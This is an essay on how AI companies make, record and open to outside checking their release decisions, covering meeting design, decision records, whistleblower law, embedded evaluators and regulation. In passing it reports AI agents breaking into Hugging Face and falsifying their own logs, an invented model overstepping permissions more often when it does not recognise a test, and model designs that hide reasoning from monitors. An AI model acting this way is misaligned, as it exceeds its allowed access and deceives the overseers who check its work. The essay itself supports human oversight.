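| 45–55 | Everyone imagines that the release has failed and writes down why. The group then picks the causes it could still check. | People who built the model are too confident in it. |
| 55–65 | The person with the strongest doubts makes the case for holding the model back. The chair adds any faults that an AI critic found and a person has confirmed. | Doubters stay quiet to avoid trouble. |
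| 65–70 | The chair reads a short checklist aloud, and the person who did each job answers. | Someone forgets a routine step. |
| 70–80 | Everyone writes a second verdict. The chair shows the first and second verdicts together, and the decision owner speaks last. | Everyone follows the first or most senior speaker. |
| 80–90 | The decision owner approves, restricts or refuses the release, and gives the reasons for the record. | The launch goes ahead because nobody objected. |

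Nobody has tested these steps together, and some have much better support than others. The round of unshared facts addresses the most thoroughly documented error, and decades of research on job interviews support separate scoring. The pre-mortem has the least evidence, but it takes only ten minutes.

The meeting may raise a question that discussion can't answer. In the example of the accounting model, the group might realise in the first 25 minutes that it needs to know how the model handles payments when it doesn't recognise a test. The chair should then stop the meeting and send somebody to find out. Janis recommended a second meeting for important decisions even when the first ends in agreement, so that people can raise doubts that occur to them afterwards.

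Few companies would hold a meeting like this for a minor update. A company that can spare only 20 minutes should keep the written verdicts and the round in which people share facts the others may not know. Written verdicts alone would not have helped the five people deciding on the accounting model, because each of them had good reason to write "release".

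## Recording the decision and protecting people who object

The agenda for the release meeting ends with the decision owner giving reasons for the decision. If nobody writes them down, the people in the room will remember them differently within weeks. OpenAI's former directors testified about ChatGPT's launch three and a half years after it happened.

A decision record is a document, written before the decision takes effect, that states who decided, what evidence they relied on and which objections they overruled. It helps anyone who has to check the decision later, and it helps the people who objected, because colleagues can't claim afterwards that nobody warned them.

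### What the record holds

In their October 2026 proposal, Rosenbacke and colleagues list five things a record should cover: the evidence and who supplied it, any challenges made before the decision, the name of the person who decided, whether the company could still halt or reverse the step, and the result. The record should also show whether the company accepted, overrode or ignored each challenge. A serious accident, or good evidence that the process had failed, would trigger a public review. A company can make these triggers more precise by writing down in advance what would reopen the decision.

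The table shows an invented record for the accounting model described earlier. In this example, the group stopped its first meeting to run more tests and met again a week later.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release the model to one customer on 12 May. It may draft payments, but one of the customer's staff must approve each one. Permission lapses on 12 August unless the owner renews it. |
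| Decision owner | Helen Marsh, head of research. Signed on 9 May. |
| Evidence, and who supplied it | Safety testers: the model exceeded its permissions in 3 of 400 tasks (the pass mark is 4). It did so in 6 of 150 tasks that they had rewritten to look less like tests. Security team: two days of trying found no way round the approval step. Nobody has tested the model with real money. |
| Objections and replies | Head of safety: wait a month, because the model oversteps five times as often when it doesn't recognise a test. Reply: partly accepted. The approval step removes the main danger, and testers will spend the month looking for the cause. Head of security: the customer deletes its logs after a day. Reply: accepted. The customer will keep them for 90 days. |
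| Can the company undo it? | Mostly. A new clause lets it suspend access within an hour instead of giving 30 days' notice. It can't recover payments already sent. |
| What would reopen it | A payment without approval, three reported oversteps in a week, or any further training of the model. |
| What happened afterwards | 2 June: the customer had switched off approval for payments under $500. The company suspended access that day, and Marsh reopened the decision. |

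The model passed the company's test, so a record of scores alone would have made this look like an easy decision. The objections show why it wasn't. Both needed more than a reply of "Noted," and the company's replies commit it to things that somebody can check.

Everything except the last row has to be in place before launch. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn about companies that log a real objection only after the decision, which makes it look as if the objector could have changed the outcome. A system that timestamps each entry and doesn't let the decision owner edit it would prevent this.

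They also want records of the earlier decisions that made a release hard to refuse, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. There may be hundreds of these decisions, so most could be recorded in a line or two. For AI agents, they propose a register that gives each agent a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions it needs, and an expiry date. Otherwise, an agent can keep following an instruction long after the person who gave it has changed jobs. A separate system should log what each agent does, because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had falsified their own logs.

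### Britain before the Iraq war

The British government has twice had to explain important decisions for which it had kept few records. In 2004 a committee led by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, reviewed the intelligence about Iraqi weapons that the government had used to argue for war. The closing paragraphs of the committee's report criticised how ministers had made decisions. Hennessy's lecture *Book launch* (2004) calls this criticism of a serving government unprecedented.

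The British Cabinet discussed Iraq as a separate agenda item 24 times in the year before the war. But a small group of ministers, officials and military officers did most of the work in about 25 separate meetings, and the Cabinet's defence committee did not meet. Officials wrote excellent papers, but the Cabinet never discussed them. Instead, Prime Minister Tony Blair and two colleagues briefed the other ministers aloud, so ministers outside the group could not ask their own departments to check the claims beforehand.

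Butler's committee concluded that this informality "risks reducing the scope for informed collective political judgement". It did not find that better papers would have prevented the war, or that earlier governments had been more careful.

The review also found that warnings had disappeared as information moved between documents. Intelligence officials had told ministers how limited their evidence was, but the government's September 2002 dossier did not make those limits clear enough. Brian Jones, a weapons expert in defence intelligence, objected that its language was too certain. His superiors thought another report justified the language, but they had not let Jones's team see that report. The review found that Jones had been right to object and that managers should have arranged for the experts to see the report. The UK Government accepted this in its formal response, *Review of Intelligence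 on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005). An AI company could make the same mistake by answering a tester's objection with evidence that the tester isn't allowed to read.

Blair had defended the process to a parliamentary committee in July 2003, a year before the review appeared. He said that the Cabinet had debated Iraq at virtually every meeting since September 2002, and that a special committee on the war had taken the defence committee's place. An insider told Hennessy that this group met almost daily, had a fixed membership and prepared plans, just as a Cabinet committee would. After the review, Blair conceded that the group had been informal before the war, and promised to make any similar group a formal committee in future.

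The government's Joint Intelligence Committee also began to record minority views in its minutes. If members couldn't agree, the chair would describe the dissent on the front of the assessment, where a busy minister would see it. AI companies could easily do the same.

Better paperwork might not have been enough. Robin Cook, who resigned from the Cabinet over the war, said that Blair had given ministers plenty of time but that most of them "had lost the habit of dissent". Hennessy also thinks the ultimate failure came in formal Cabinet meetings, where ministers could have asked hard questions but did not.

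### Covid and the disappearing messages

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its findings on political decisions in November 2025. *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, a statement by the inquiry's chair, Hallett, says that the UK government "largely bypassed traditional Cabinet government" at the start of the pandemic. In Scotland a small group around the first minister, Nicola Sturgeon, made the decisions, often without other ministers and advisers. Nobody took minutes of the group's "gold command" meetings, so the inquiry found it "difficult to understand the nature and extent of the discussions" (Cobham, *Covid inquiry latest*).

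Much of the discussion in London took place on WhatsApp, and some of the messages have been lost. Martin Reynolds, a senior official in Boris Johnson's office, turned on disappearing messages in one group about a month before the government announced the inquiry. PoliticsHome reports that Reynolds could not recall why, but said officials had properly recorded the same information elsewhere. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 30 October 2023* (2023), Reynolds also says that remote working had greatly increased WhatsApp use, that the vast majority of messages were "ephemeral", and that people made decisions in the normal way. Rishi Sunak, then chancellor, reportedly told the inquiry that he had lost access to his messages after changing his phone several times. When the BBC asked about this, he insisted that he was helping the inquiry "expansively", according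 to The Press and Journal.

Reynolds's defence is probably right about most of the messages. People working from home typed things that they would otherwise have said in a corridor, where no one would have recorded them. But once the messages are gone, no one can check whether a few of them mattered.

The inquiry's gravest finding is that a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England during the first wave. Hallett attributes the delay to poor planning and a failure to see the danger, and her statement does not mention WhatsApp, so it would be wrong to blame the delay on informal messaging. The clearest harm from the missing records was that the inquiry could learn less from what had happened.

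An AI company can require that every release decision be recorded before it takes effect, even if staff have already agreed to it by message. It can also keep work messages for a few years, since it can't stop staff from discussing releases there.

### Judging the reasoning, not the result

Anyone who reads the record of a release after it has gone badly already knows the outcome. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tested how knowing the outcome affects people's judgement of a decision. They told students about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate. In one version the man survived, and in another he died.

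The students rated the doctor's decision on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). They knew everything the doctor had known, including the 8%, but still rated the decision higher when the patient lived. Over five studies, Baron and Hershey found similar effects with gambles and with ratings of the decision-maker's competence. Most students who were asked whether the outcome should count thought it shouldn't, but it affected their ratings anyway.

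This bias could lead a company to punish the wrong people. A careful decision owner who approves 20 releases, each with a 2% risk of serious harm, has a 33% chance of causing at least one disaster. A careless owner who approves five releases, each with a 10% risk, has a 59% chance of causing none. If the company judges them by results, it may well fire the careful owner and promote the careless one.

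To prevent this, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose judging how the owner decided. Reviewers can follow this rule more easily if they read the record and write down their verdict before learning the outcome. That won't work after a famous accident, but it will for most releases. The company should also review a few randomly chosen successful releases each year, because a bad decision can still turn out well.

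A bad outcome is still a good reason to look for a mistake, because real reviewers seldom know everything the decision owner knew, whereas the students had all the doctor's information. Repeated bad outcomes are stronger evidence. If an owner recorded a 2% risk of serious harm for each of ten releases and four of them caused such harm, the estimates were almost certainly too low.

### When people fear that a court will read it

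The most serious objection to decision records, raised by lawyers, is that they can be used against the company in court. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand the other's relevant documents, so an injured customer's lawyer could demand a page headed "Objections and replies". Copying in the company's lawyer does not exempt an ordinary business document. Staff who know this may write less, or write mainly to protect themselves.

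The US Federal Reserve provides some evidence of how records affect debate. In 1993, members of its interest-rate committee learned that transcripts of their meetings existed, and the Fed agreed to publish them after five years. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) found that members then became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) found that less experienced members prepared more thoroughly but also conformed more. The benefit of better preparation seemed to outweigh the harm. The effect on a release meeting might be smaller, because a two-page record is less intimidating than a verbatim transcript.

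Keeping no record is also risky. In Epic Games's lawsuit against Google, the judge found that Google had let employees' chats be deleted automatically when it should have kept them. He told the jury that it could assume the lost chats would have hurt Google's case, and Google lost in December 2023. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let shareholders sue the directors of an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had been linked to three deaths, partly because the board's minutes showed no regular discussion of food safety. Many large American companies, including OpenAI's for-profit arm, are incorporated in Delaware.

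A good record can also protect the owner in court. It hurts the company most when it shows that a clear warning went unanswered, and in that case the company probably deserves some consequences.

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest keeping most of the record sealed. An outside supervisor would read all of it, and the public would get a summary stating that the record exists, who owned the decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened. The supervisor would keep the challengers' names confidential. If the company withheld anything else, it would have to give a reason and a date when the secrecy ends. For the accounting model, the summary might read:

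> Helen Marsh approved a limited release on 9 May. Two colleagues objected. The company accepted one objection and part of the other. It suspended access on 2 June after the customer switched off a safeguard.

This would tell rivals and criminals almost nothing useful. But the supervisor does not exist yet, and a private agreement to seal a document can't override a court order; only a law could. American law already bars the official accident board's report on a plane crash from being used as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so that investigators can be frank. Legislators could protect reviews of AI accidents in the same way, but they should not protect the original decision record, because people harmed by a release would lose some of their best evidence.

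### Giving objectors somewhere to go

A chair can give a doubter ten minutes to speak in the meeting but can do little to protect that person's next promotion. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line and nobody may punish them for it. They also want whoever challenges a decision to have pay and promotion that don't depend on it going ahead.

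OpenAI and Anthropic both offer an anonymous reporting channel, as many companies do. But anonymity offers the least protection for the reports that matter most here, because so few people have seen the evidence. If only four people have seen a worrying test result, a manager who receives an anonymous note about it has a one-in-four chance of guessing the sender. Reports should therefore go to someone outside the managers' control, who can investigate without passing on the note. In the British intelligence agencies, employees can take matters of conscience in confidence to a Staff Counsellor. After the Butler Review, the government gave the analysts who draft intelligence assessments access to the counsellor and set up a similar arrangement for defence intelligence.

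Objectors also need a way to reach the board without going through the chief executive. The simplest way is for the board's safety committee to hold a private session with the testers before each major release. If every tester attends, no one has to volunteer, and managers can't tell from the calendar who complained.

The right to speak to outsiders is more controversial. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. They asked companies to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, and to promise not to retaliate against staff who went public before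 that channel existed.

Companies have good reasons to resist public warnings from staff. A warning can reveal how a model works or how to misuse it, and some warnings will be mistaken. Letting staff report instead to an independent organisation that can read confidential material would address most of these worries, provided staff know exactly what they may tell it.

### What the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers, or a colleague with authority to investigate if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic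 risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and brief officers and directors every quarter. If an employee shows that making a report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove that it would have punished them the same way without the report.

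These rights are useful, but they would not cover many disputes about releases. For example, a tester who thought the GPT-4o update was too flattering probably could not have claimed to foresee 50 deaths in one incident. California's older whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected crime or breach of regulations, but releasing a flawed model is often legal.

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026. It protects people beyond current employees, including contractors and former employees. Companies with at least 50 workers must have a reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond on its substance within three months. People can also report directly to the authorities, and they can go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if the danger to the public is imminent. Each member state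 decides whether companies must accept anonymous reports. The directive is likely to help an engineer in Dublin much more than one in San Francisco, where many release decisions are made.

Neither law lists private evaluators such as METR among the people staff may tell, so an employee who confides in one has to rely on the company's own rules for protection.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

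A public dispute over those rules began in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

All three had been pressing for more cooperation on safety between companies. They worried about new model designs that would write out less of their reasoning and so be harder to monitor. Balesni and others proposed that companies agree to avoid such designs. Balesni discussed the proposal with a board member and with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit. Balesni says that OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt and that he had removed company secrets from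 the proposal. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak messaged him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, a private messaging app.

On 1 September a news site reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI looked for the source of the leak. Its investigators asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with an outside researcher to disappear. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. About a week later, the company called the three to separate meetings at the same time and fired them.

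OpenAI says the three researchers broke "clear policies" on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it says its investigation uncovered more than the three had disclosed, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It told the Journal that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. It has also referred to a "pattern of misconduct" without giving details publicly, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

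The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. Korbak says OpenAI told him only verbally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Wang says OpenAI's reason for firing her was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had asked OpenAI nearly a year earlier to remove that access, opened a sensitive message by mistake, and reported it at once. OpenAI says it had no problem with the access itself.

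Outsiders can't settle who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish for legal reasons or to protect the employees' privacy. Its concern about secrets is reasonable, since a new model design is very valuable to a rival. Korbak only infers that his safety warnings were the real cause, and Balesni has said that part of him wishes it were just a badly run investigation. But if the policies were as clear as OpenAI says, it could, without revealing any secret, quote the one that each researcher broke. The researchers say it didn't do so even privately.

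Better records would have helped both sides. If OpenAI had given written reasons, the researchers could have answered them. The researchers might also have been able to show that their messages contained no secrets if they had kept them. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. They do protect conversations when a phone is stolen, but they also leave an honest person with no way to prove what was said.

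The dispute also shows how hard it can be for staff to tell what they may discuss with outsiders. Greenblatt was an employee of one outside organisation, a contractor for another and a critic who had publicly urged an investigation. Permission to discuss one subject with him as METR's contractor did not obviously cover other subjects or other apps. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns. Such fear matters even if OpenAI's decision was justified, because evaluators depend on staff to tell them where to look.

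In a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the three researchers asked the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi calls the clarity of those rules a key early test. OpenAI has said it strongly agrees with the letter's recommendations, which also include keeping models monitorable and bringing in outside auditors.

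Anthropic offers a partial example. It told staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures. A fuller rule would also name the approved channels, require the company to keep messages sent through them, and identify someone who must answer questions about unclear cases within a day. An employee who followed that person's advice could not be punished for it, even if the advice turned out to be wrong. Before dismissing someone whose objection appeared in a recent decision record, a company would have to give its reasons in writing to a board member who had no part in that release.

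## Letting outsiders check the decision

Staff can tell outside evaluators where to look, but how useful the evaluators are also depends on what the company lets them see and publish, and on whether they can stop a release. The table lists four kinds of outside check, from weakest to strongest.

| Kind of check | What the outsider sees, and when | Who pays | Who can edit the findings | What happens on disagreement |
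|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a report | The company's written argument, sometimes with unpublished passages, often after release | Usually the reviewer's donors | The company can remove secrets. | The reviewer publishes the disagreement. |
| Testing the model | What the model does in tests, usually shortly before release | The company supplies the model and may pay a fee. | The company may have to approve publication. | The company decides. |
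| Working inside the company | Training records, internal results and staff, from training onwards | Donors or the company | The company can remove secrets. | The evaluator appeals to executives or the board, and can usually publish. |
| Holding power to stop a release | Everything an evaluator inside the company sees | A levy or a shared fund | The supervisor, who must still protect secrets | The release waits while the company appeals. |

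AVERI, an auditing institute led by the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, has proposed its own scale of four "assurance levels", according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI argues that a credible audit needs deep access. Access has improved a good deal in 2026, but Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote in October that no AI company had yet said who outside the company could stop anything.

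### Reviewing Anthropic's Risk Reports

In its Risk Reports, Anthropic argues that the danger from its models is acceptably low. METR has checked parts of that argument and has seen information that the public can't.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a separate Anthropic report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, using an unredacted copy that contained five passages missing from the public version. It then reviewed the February Risk Report's section on AI that automates AI research. In an updated version of this second review, METR also drew on evidence from the first, including the unredacted copy, a draft of an internal review of the sabotage report, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) published both versions of its review of the February section and expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with the changes described in the update.

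In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But unlike Anthropic, it thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also found that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The review came out on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it covered, which was too late to inform decisions made in July about those models.

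On the same day, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, based on interviews with staff and about 11 weeks of internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but the study discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

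Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a fair reason to keep them from the public, since faster progress was the risk METR was studying, but a weaker reason to keep them from, say, a government agency that could check METR's reasoning in confidence.

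A company can avoid awkward findings by hiring an agreeable reviewer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust offers some protection against this because it can request an outside review and approve the reviewers. It would offer more if it chose the reviewers itself.

### Testing the model

Outside testers can find faults that the company left out of its report. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says outside tests help confirm its safety claims and guard against blind spots. In the exercise METR ran with four companies in early 2026, the testers could also read the models' raw reasoning, which companies often hide from customers.

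But a tester who sees only the model can't tell what the company rewarded during training, or which worrying results it has already explained away. Tests also lose their value if the company trains a model on the questions, even by accident. MINT Research describes one remedy, a testing method that Google DeepMind staff say prevents Google from seeing the evaluator's questions.

Testers may also have to keep their findings secret. Reuters saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the AI company's consent, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Under such terms, a tester who found a serious danger the day before launch could tell the company but might not be allowed to tell anyone else.

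### Working inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Evaluators with this access, called embedded evaluators, can follow a model's development and ask staff about it, instead of first seeing the model a week before launch.

The negotiations were difficult. Reuters' sources said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators published, although their leaders had publicly endorsed editorial independence. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over full reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. A week later, it announced its agreement with METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside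 Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the terms.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them also published their own terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Access | Publication |
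|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people have roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but not to customer data, legally privileged papers or model architecture. | Anthropic can't veto findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly. |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their safeguards, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people spend four months on agreed claims and models, and speak to staff whom OpenAI approves. | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable. |
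| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | METR sets its own priorities within that run. | METR publishes after OpenAI removes confidential information. |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect faults such as deception | Staff spend six weeks with a handful of models. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more. | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. |
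| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Researchers work at OpenAI and use Goodfire's own tools. | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will publish some. |

METR's role at Anthropic is broader than the outside evaluators' roles at OpenAI. OpenAI's agreements are closer to commissioned studies of particular questions, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of organisations but concludes that the agreements do not meet Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work.

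The tightest limits are on the evaluators' access to OpenAI's staff. Apollo can suggest people to interview, but OpenAI selects them. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

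It matters which staff a company allows to speak to outside evaluators, as an invented example shows. Suppose three of a company's 600 employees know about a fault. If the company approves 20 people at random, the chance that they include any of the three is only about 10%. If anyone may speak to the evaluators in confidence, and each of the three independently has a 50% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one comes forward is 88%. The 10% figure would be higher if the company picked staff who work on the right subject, and lower if it picked them to hide the fault.

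Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. This protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it may also keep a true and damaging remark out of the report. Apollo can, however, disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI can withhold material to protect security or intellectual property, or because sharing it is technically infeasible.

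Transluce's agreement with OpenAI has the most useful provision for a release decision. OpenAI can remove confidential information from the public report, but the Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a release, receives the complete version. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. However, the published terms don't require OpenAI to wait for Transluce's findings before a release.

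### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies let it use their models for free. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot either, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and desks. OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team and can reject people over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest.

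Anthropic has a different arrangement with the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays for this work but says pooled or government funding would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such evaluation over five years. Yet Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent and says they should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Accenture is large enough to survive losing a client, but the partners in charge of a contract this size would badly want to keep it.

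An evaluator can also be too close to a company without taking its money. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, partly because METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges doubts that METR's staff would count as independent under financial auditing rules. METR also has few staff, and Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR.

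METR's November reviews are some evidence against this, because METR told the public that Anthropic had understated something important just as the company was preparing to sell shares. But METR also agreed that the risk was low. A finding that Anthropic should cancel a major release would be a much harder test of METR's independence.

### What the law requires of the decision

An evaluator under contract can do only what the company agreed to. Laws can require more, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, addresses the release decision most directly. A company that signs its safety chapter promises to assess whether a powerful model's risks are acceptable before going ahead, and to send a report on the model to the EU's AI Office.

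In the report, the company must justify its decision to proceed by explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and what safety margin it has allowed. It must also identify foreseeable conditions in which that justification would fail, describe how it made the decision, and state whether outsiders' views informed it. The code separately requires companies to allocate responsibility for overseeing, managing, monitoring and checking these risks. The company that launched its coding model because nobody spoke on the Tuesday call would have struggled to write any of this down honestly.

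Signatories also have to use independent outside evaluators, unless the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or a proper search finds nobody qualified. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the act's rules for these models. It can also require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. But the reports go to officials, so the public may never read a company's reasons.

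California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, focuses on what large developers must publish and does not define an unacceptable level of risk. Each developer must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model. When it releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, including failing to follow its own framework.

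In June 2025, New York legislators passed a version of the RAISE Act that went further than California's law. It would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought the act closer to California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

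None of these three measures requires a company to get an official's approval before release. The US government has mostly relied on agreements with companies. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a federal institute test major new models before and after release, but gave it no veto. In September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI described its part as a promise to have its safety controls independently assessed, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

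The government can still end access to a model after its release, as the June 2026 directive did with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. A company could plan much more easily for a pre-launch review with known tests and a deadline than for an order that arrives after customers have started using the model.

### How the companies' frameworks score

California's approach works only as well as the frameworks companies write. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a quotation and a reason for each score.

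Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 54%. That is still three times the median, and the companies could have reached it by adopting measures that at least one of them had already promised.

The gap was widest for governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The median score was 20%, compared with 75% for the imaginary company. Anthropic was the only company to describe in detail a role like that of an executive risk officer, and eight of the twelve scored zero on this. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and didn't make clear who had the final say or a veto.

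These scores measure what companies promised, not what they did, so a company's practices could be better or worse than its score suggests. The scoring also involved judgement, and the benchmark came from an earlier paper by some of the same people. Several companies, including Anthropic, have since rewritten their frameworks, so the ranking may have changed. But anyone can read the vague wording for themselves, and it matters legally. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as breaking a framework under California's law, and a prosecutor would have particular trouble proving that a company had failed to do something it only said it "may consider".

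### A supervisor who could stop a release

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the comparison shows that evaluators lack the supervisors' independence and powers. A bank can't cut off a supervisor's pay after an argument. The supervisor can question the bank, then warn it, then give it an order, and finally restrict what it does.

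Rosenbacke and colleagues would give AI companies a supervisor with similar powers. Participating companies would pay into a shared fund managed by an independent body. Inside each company, a team with the same access as an employee would take concerns to a named senior person, then to the board, and then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. One member of the team could stop any action on a short, published list, which might include starting a very large training run, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, or letting AI agents work outside a closed test environment. That person would not report to the chief executive, who therefore couldn't dismiss them.

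The case for this is strongest if the supervisor notices what insiders miss. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposed releases, a majority vote among five reviewers let through 32 bad releases and 892 good ones. Suppose a supervisor then stops half of those bad releases and wrongly delays 5% of the good ones. That prevents 16 bad releases but causes about 45 needless delays, which is worthwhile if a bad release does more than about three times as much damage as a needless delay. A supervisor who reads only the reports the reviewers have already read will catch far fewer bad releases.

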